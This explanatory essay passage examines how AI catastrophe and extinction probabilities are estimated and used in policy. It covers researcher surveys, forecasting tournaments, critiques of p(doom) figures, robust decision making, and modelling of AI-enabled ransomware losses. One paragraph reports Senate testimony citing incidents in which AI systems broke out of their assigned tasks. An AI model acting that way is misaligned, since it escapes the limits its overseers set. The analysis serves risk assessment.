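Some critics argue that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the final estimate too low. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to shrink the product whatever they are about. Ten premises at 90% each give 35%. People may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people have handled the problem badly, so the next premise may be more likely than it seems today. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Seitz made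 an extreme version of it when he compared the nuclear winter calculation to 40 coin tosses.

Carlsmith discussed these biases himself. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, so their product is a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original estimate. But he admitted that he was already familiar with the six-premise version, so the agreement means little. His better defense was that people who estimate the conclusion directly can overlook how many things have to go wrong together. The estimate is probably off in the direction the objection claims, but nobody knows by how much.

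### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15% of those invited took part. The organizers gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question:

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
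|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median in the last row is 10%, twice the 5% in the first, probably because naming a specific route makes the disaster easier to imagine. A survey whose result can double with the wording is not precise enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk.

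The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. A campaigner can therefore accurately quote the mean of 16%, and a skeptic the median of 5%, from the same question. The low response rate could also have skewed the results if worried researchers were more or less likely than others to reply.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer in the range of 40 to 60% to an adapted version of the first question before the event. The organizers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced since the question was first asked. But people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already.

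*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some low estimates of the probability of catastrophe may therefore come from people who have not considered the arguments for it. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to keep reading about them.

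Probability estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would have met the financial threshold.

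### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, wanted to find out whether argument could bring the estimates together. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Over four months in 2022, the participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organizers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts.

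The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers offered money for persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

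This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on AI, but it doesn't show who is right about extinction. The experts' average for those AI results was about 2.5 times the superforecasters', while their estimate of extinction was about eight times as high. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction estimate by 2.5 gives about 1%, a third of the experts' figure. Different expectations about AI progress may therefore explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, which none of the 38 questions tested.

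The institute then ran a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. After weeks of discussion, the 11 participants who were worried about AI still gave a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the 11 skeptics gave 0.12%. Their estimates for very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, so much of their dispute was about how soon AI could become so dangerous. The researchers traced many of the disagreements to general views of how the world works, such as how quickly societies change, which a few weeks of argument about AI were unlikely to alter.

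The newest large exercise asks people to estimate the danger separately under different rates of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the institute questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median expert estimates:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
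|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Readers can combine these estimates with their own expectations. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a risk of roughly 4% by 2100, and someone who gives it a 75% chance gets about 8%. These results are approximate because medians do not average exactly. Working through the calculation also lets two people find out whether they disagree about the speed of AI or about its danger. The estimates do not show that experts have become more worried since 2022, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than one that kills everyone.

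The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters' estimate was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. Superforecasters as a group do seem to expect harm from AI, and their low figures in 2022 reflected doubt that the harm would grow into extinction.

### The case against using the figures

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by citing similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts.

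An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried to use animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help, because the worry is about future technology. World3 had the same weakness, since fifty years of growth could not test the collapse it projected.

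Narayanan and Kapoor point to asteroids as an example of a good theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Scientists must also estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests, and Narayanan and Kapoor think data from nuclear tests and some physics are enough for that. The nuclear winter dispute shows that such calculations can differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast with AI still holds, because the nuclear winter researchers knew which quantities they needed to measure.

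Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might rate a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, yet the two would score almost the same on ordinary questions. Telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

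Forecasters' skill at judging rare events can be tested much faster by asking them only about unlikely events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those estimates are right, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If none does, the estimates were probably too high. But nobody knows whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI, so the lack of a reference class remains a serious problem.

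Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that produce them. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify the estimates. This principle about the burden of proof is not evidence that the risk is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that p(doom) estimates are even a good way to communicate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

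### The replies

Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, answered in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. This is a good argument for forecasting AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because nobody could ever check those forecasts.

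A stronger reply is that governments cannot avoid the question. Carlsmith wrote that people's actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if they make no forecast. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. It is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%:

$10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%

A government that weighs costs and benefits and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk is below the break-even level. If the tournament's medians, 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, were estimates of this disaster, both would justify the rule, so the eightfold difference between them would not affect the decision. If the rule cost $100 billion, the break-even risk would rise to 2%, and only the experts' estimate would justify it.

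*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly examines how high a probability of catastrophe a well-meaning planner should accept in return for the faster economic growth that AI might bring. This requires assumptions about the value of growth and of human survival, but people can debate those openly without first agreeing on the risk.

Refusing to use numbers can also favor one side. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay pointed out that this is a confident judgment about an uncertain risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. If governments change nothing because the estimates are uncertain, AI companies can continue as before, which is safe only if the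 risk is low.

These replies show that a decision needs some judgment of the risk, but not that the published percentages are good judgments. Another reader raised the problem, which affects both sides, that most estimates do not specify how much safety work they assume. If forecasters give a low figure because they expect companies and governments to respond to the danger, that figure is not evidence that a response is unnecessary.

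### The figures in public debate

In September 2026 these estimates reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10 per cent within the next decade," as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

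Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside compare it to a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Few news readers would have noticed how much the time limit matters. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year. That is more than 25 times the annual rate implied by the tournament experts' 3% by 2100, which is about 0.04%.

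Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Their ideas included a mandatory "kill switch" for AI systems and a special committee. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and President Trump said he was not concerned. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

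Hubinger's number did not prompt the most drastic proposal, a ban on artificial superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is dated September 3, five days before Coxon's post. In March, his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quoted AI executives who had said they would like to slow down, but gave no probability of catastrophe. Nothing in either announcement depends on the size of the risk. Sanders has also cited Hinton's 10 to 20%, according to Kashmir Reader, but he used it as evidence that respected insiders are afraid, and 5% would have served almost as well.

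Kokotajlo used a number more carefully when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, but no probability of extinction. He used that estimate to support his claim that Congress had little time. As evidence of the danger itself, he cited recent incidents in which AI systems had broken out of their assigned tasks. Senators could investigate those incidents without accepting any estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

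Anthropic also described the risk in words when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document closely and thought the company had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly.

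Nolan wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the probability "that AI destroys humanity" at 10 to 25%, a figure from outside the prospectus. But Axios quotes Amodei as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which could include outcomes that people survive. The prospectus warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers normally price a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. News coverage of the prospectus quotes no probability from it, so investors who wanted to price this risk had to supply their own.

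## Methods for using a risk model that cannot be tested in advance

Investors who read Anthropic's prospectus had to judge a danger that nobody can test in advance, as Mansholt did when he read about World3. Researchers have several ways to use models of such dangers. In robust decision making, they look for policies that would work in many different futures. Model intercomparison shows why rival models disagree, and sensitivity auditing checks how much trust a model deserves. A newer approach is to measure what AI systems can do and estimate the harm that would follow.

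### Policies for many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study from RAND, an American research institute. They called the World3 debate "a canonical example of the weaknesses of computer simulation models," because no test could settle which feedbacks belonged in the model. Expert panels had done no better. In 1964 one panel made eight predictions for the year 2000, including mining on the Moon, and seven were wrong.

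Lempert and colleagues therefore stopped asking what would happen. They asked which actions would turn out reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Their method has four steps:

1. The people involved list the possible policies, the uncertainties, the ways they would measure success, and the relationships that might connect these.
2. A computer runs each policy in hundreds to millions of futures, with different numbers and, where possible, different equations.
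3. The analysts compare the policies and look for one that does tolerably in most of the futures.
4. They search for futures in which that policy fails, improve it and repeat the process. At the end they describe the failures they could not remove.

They compare policies by their regret, the amount a policy loses by not being the best choice for the future that arrives:

regret = best score any policy gets in that future − score of this policy

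An invented example shows how this can change a decision about AI. Under light rules, companies release new models when they like. Under staged checks, outside testers must approve each much stronger model. The scores run from 0 to 100, with regret in brackets:

| Future | Light rules | Staged checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 70 (0) | 60 (10) |
| Progress is rapid and AI is easy to control | 100 (0) | 80 (20) |
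| Progress is rapid and AI is hard to control | 10 (50) | 60 (0) |
| **Largest regret** | **50** | **20** |

A government that thinks the second future is most likely would choose light rules, which score 100 there against 80 for staged checks. Light rules also score highest in the first future. But staged checks never score more than 20 points below the best option for a given future, while light rules can score 50 below it, so a government that wants to avoid large mistakes would choose staged checks.

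This choice still requires thinking about probability. Staged checks have the higher average score only if the chance of the third future is above a threshold, which falls between 17% and 29% depending on how likely the other two are. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and still chooses the checks is accepting a lower average score in exchange for protection against the third future. Lempert and colleagues bring in probabilities at this late stage, when only a few uncertainties still matter, to show decision makers which assumptions their choice depends on.

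The best policy is often one that changes as evidence arrives. Lempert and colleagues tried their method on economic growth and the environment, using an adapted version of a small model called Wonderland. No fixed policy did well in enough futures. They ended up with a policy that set ten-year environmental targets, adjusted its measures every year, and eased off if the costs became too high. In the AI example, a government could keep light rules until tests showed that AI was becoming hard to control. This might score nearly as well as the better policy in every future if the warning came early enough, but a warning that came too late would lead to the same result as light rules.

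Kohring's *Avoiding Chaos in Wonderland* shows how late a warning can come. In one well-known run of the Wonderland model, pollution per unit of output falls by 1% a year. Income and population grow for about 90 years just as they do in a run that avoids collapse, and then the environment and the economy collapse. In Kohring's version, the collapse never comes if pollution per unit falls by more than about 3.85% a year. If it falls more slowly, a pollution tax can make up the difference. If the tax is too low, people are richer than they would be under the right tax until the collapse, when they lose the whole gain.

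The main objection to robust decision making is that analysts can determine the answer by choosing which futures to include. If the analyst leaves the third future out of the table, light rules have no regret. Suppose the analyst instead adds a fourth future, in which the checks let a reckless foreign competitor take the lead. Light rules score 60 in that future and staged checks score 5. The largest regret for staged checks is now 55, and light rules win. The choice of end date can also change the answer. An analyst who stopped Wonderland after 80 years would recommend the low tax.

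Simulating many futures partly addresses this problem. Kohring notes that critics had accused scenario modelers of picking the assumptions that suited them, and that large ensembles were meant to avoid this charge. But if a model leaves out substitution, even a million runs will not include a future in which it occurs. Lempert and colleagues acknowledged that their method is most vulnerable when the futures are not diverse enough, and that there was no accepted standard for judging whether they are. They advised analysts to include doubtful futures and later remove any that proved both important and implausible.

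If an analyst scores extinction at minus one million, the policy that does worse in that future loses, however unlikely that future is. Lempert and colleagues knew that choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret can give unreasonable results for rare disasters, and that people can manipulate the method by misstating their beliefs. They used regret to guide a discussion rather than as an automatic rule. For AI, that discussion would have to include people who disagree about the danger, because each side will think of futures that the other leaves out.

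### Rival models, same inputs

Two models may give different answers because they use different inputs or different equations. In a model intercomparison, several teams run their own models on identical inputs, so any remaining differences must come from the models.

Climate scientists have compared models on a large scale since 1995 through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In one standard experiment, every team raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, which doubles it in 70 years. In a recent round, the models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Because the carbon dioxide was the same, researchers could look for the cause of the spread inside the models, and they traced much of it to their treatment of clouds. The comparison could not show which model was right, so the UN climate panel used other evidence, including past temperatures, and judged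 2.5°C to 4°C the likely range.

AI forecasters do not seem to have organized a full exercise of this kind. The AI 2027 team did nearly the reverse when two forecasters put their own numbers into the same program. Comparing the results shows how much the forecasters' opinions affect the forecast, but it cannot reveal a fault in the equations they share.

The numbers from that model show what an intercomparison could add. Suppose one team assumes that AI needs 16 more doublings of its time horizon to become a superhuman coder and that each takes 4.5 months. Another assumes ten doublings, the first taking 4.5 months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. Before accounting for AI's help with research, the first team expects to wait 72 months and the second 29, a gap of 43 months. If both teams use ten doublings, the gap shrinks to 16 months, all of it due to the shape of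 the curve, meaning whether the doublings speed up. If both use 16, the gap due to the curve is 35 months. The teams would therefore need to try several sets of inputs, since a single set could make the curve look either fairly unimportant or decisive.

They would also learn from the exercise what to study next. Evidence about the work a superhuman coder must do would narrow the dispute over the number of doublings, and a longer record of AI performance would help narrow the dispute over the curve. The National Academies recommended comparing nuclear winter models for much the same reason.

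The method's main weakness is that models can agree because they share a mistake. Climate teams borrow one another's code and learn from the same textbooks. AI forecasters are a small community that relies heavily on METR's measurements, so five matching timelines might provide little more evidence than one. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, suggest combining related models that each make different compromises, though they warn that this takes extra work and care. An AI intercomparison would be more informative if it included models built by economists who expect slow progress.

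### Auditing a model

The researcher Andrea Saltelli and colleagues extended sensitivity analysis into sensitivity auditing, which covers the whole process of building a model and using it to support a policy. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a manifesto Saltelli and 21 co-authors published in *Nature* in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, makes a similar case.

An auditor first checks whether the people behind the model have an interest in the answer or built the model for a different purpose. Edmonds and Gershenson trace many failures of policy models to the second problem, in which people assume that a model that worked for one task will work for another. Using World3 to study pollution from AI data centers is an example.

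Next, the auditor lists what the model leaves out, including assumptions so familiar that nobody wrote them down. The auditor then varies the uncertain inputs together, because changing them one at a time can miss combinations that matter, as the 1970s tests of World3 showed. Last, the auditor decides how precise the published answer may be. The 2020 manifesto also warned against adding detail for its own sake, because every new parameter adds uncertainty.

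Applying the last two steps to the time-horizon method in AI 2027 gives a much wider range than a single month. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 to 5.5 months, and each later one takes the same time as the one before or up to 15% less. Reaching Lifland's threshold of 16 doublings then takes 28 to 88 months, again before any allowance for AI's help. Counting from early 2025, the range is mid-2027 to mid-2032. The team published a spread of dates, but an auditor would have questioned the fixed 10% reduction that titotal later criticized.

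Sometimes an auditor should conclude that a model does not support any probability estimate. Edmonds and Gershenson argue that models of complex systems are more useful for tracing some of the possible outcomes than for estimating how likely each one is. They are skeptical of officials who want a prediction "however rough," since a random number from a complicated program would satisfy that request.

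Almost any model of an unprecedented event will fail a strict sensitivity audit, so someone who dislikes a model's conclusion can use the audit to dismiss the model without offering a better one. Seitz's attack on the TTAPS paper mixed sound complaints of the kind an auditor might raise with irrelevant ones about publicity. A fair auditor would also ask who chose the assumptions behind carrying on as before, and what those assumptions leave out.

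### From test scores to expected losses

Most estimates of AI catastrophe begin with a forecaster's judgment of the final outcome. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, argues for models that trace each step from an AI system's abilities to the damage. Such models could estimate the chance that harm passes a given level within a given time, and could combine test results, expert opinion and reports of past incidents.

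Cyberattacks are a good place to start because they already happen often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

Their most detailed example is a ransomware attack, in which criminals steal a company's files, encrypt them and demand money. The attackers are groups of about ten people who break in through unpatched software, and the victims have 75 to 250 employees. The team first estimated the yearly losses without any significant help from AI:

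| Quantity | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying these gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

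The estimate is rough, as its first number shows. The team started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and assumed that some 200 were groups of the right size. It then estimated that 40% of groups attack companies like these, 40% both steal and encrypt files, and 29% break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. The yearly loss would be $10 million with one group and $410 million with 40.

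The chance of success is also a product of probabilities, because the attackers have to get in, take control, move through the network, copy the files and encrypt them. AI could increase that chance by making each step slightly more likely to succeed. If an attack has nine steps that each succeed 74% of the time, it works about 7% of the time. Raising each step to 79% increases the attack's chance of success to about 12%.

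Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI must find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to re-estimate each quantity in the risk model, supposing that criminals had an AI able to solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one benchmark to one quantity in this way.

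The work was demanding. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates for the ransomware model, discuss them with the others, and then give them again. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for a world without AI and gave a figure a third as high.

For the other eight models, the team replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it told to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

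These are the simulated experts' results for yearly losses from the ransomware attack:

| AI available to the criminals | Most likely loss | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The best in October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every task used in the model | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The first row spans a factor of about 200. Its most likely value, $103 million, is close to the $102 million baseline, but this does not mean that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best estimates, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the first row no longer describes the current danger.

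The AI of that time increased expected losses in seven of the nine models and appeared to reduce them in the other two. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction arose because these simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare large losses and lowered the average.

The weakest step in the model is the one from test scores to crime. Murray and colleagues state that no objective data connect a benchmark score to any of the quantities in their model, so that step depends entirely on judgment. In some places the connection is hard to see. They tied ransom size to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, although they accepted that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. Because the model starts from measured scores, its final dollar figure can look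 better supported than it is. The team advised against using the model's exact numbers for decisions.

The models also leave out any improvement in defenses, and they cannot account for a new kind of attack, because multiplying a baseline of zero gives zero. This limits the method's usefulness for studying an AI takeover, which has no baseline either.

People can check parts of the model against events, which they cannot do with estimates of extinction. The team calculated that if all ransomware criminals earned as much as the groups in its example, they would collect about $600 million a year. An industry estimate put the 2024 total at $813 million. This rough agreement supports the model's baseline, though not its figures for AI's effect.

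Later events could also test those figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as observations arrive. Suppose experts think AI is equally likely to leave a certain type of attack at 10 cases a year or to double it to 20. If 18 independent cases then occur in a year, the probability of a doubling rises from 50% to 92%, but if 15 occur, it rises only to 60%. A realistic network would need far more variables, and analysts would have to rule out other causes, such as a change in policing.

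### The EU's code of practice

Some AI companies have promised to do their own risk modeling. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may influence what people expect of advanced AI developers worldwide.

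That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk," meaning the most advanced ones. Companies that sign it agree to describe how each such risk could lead to harm, model those paths, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They should use the results to decide what to test, and update the analysis with what they learn after release. They must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

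The code lets a company express its estimate either as a range of probabilities and costs or as a word such as "moderate." Using a word is reasonable where a number would be a guess. But two companies can mean different things by "moderate," and a regulator cannot tell from the word which assumption to challenge.

The company that wants to sell the model also estimates its risk. The chapter requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless the company cannot find a qualified evaluator or shows that the model is about as safe as one that already complies. These tests can establish what the model is able to do, but not how many criminals would use it or how much damage they would cause. The company's own judgment can affect the result most on those last two questions.
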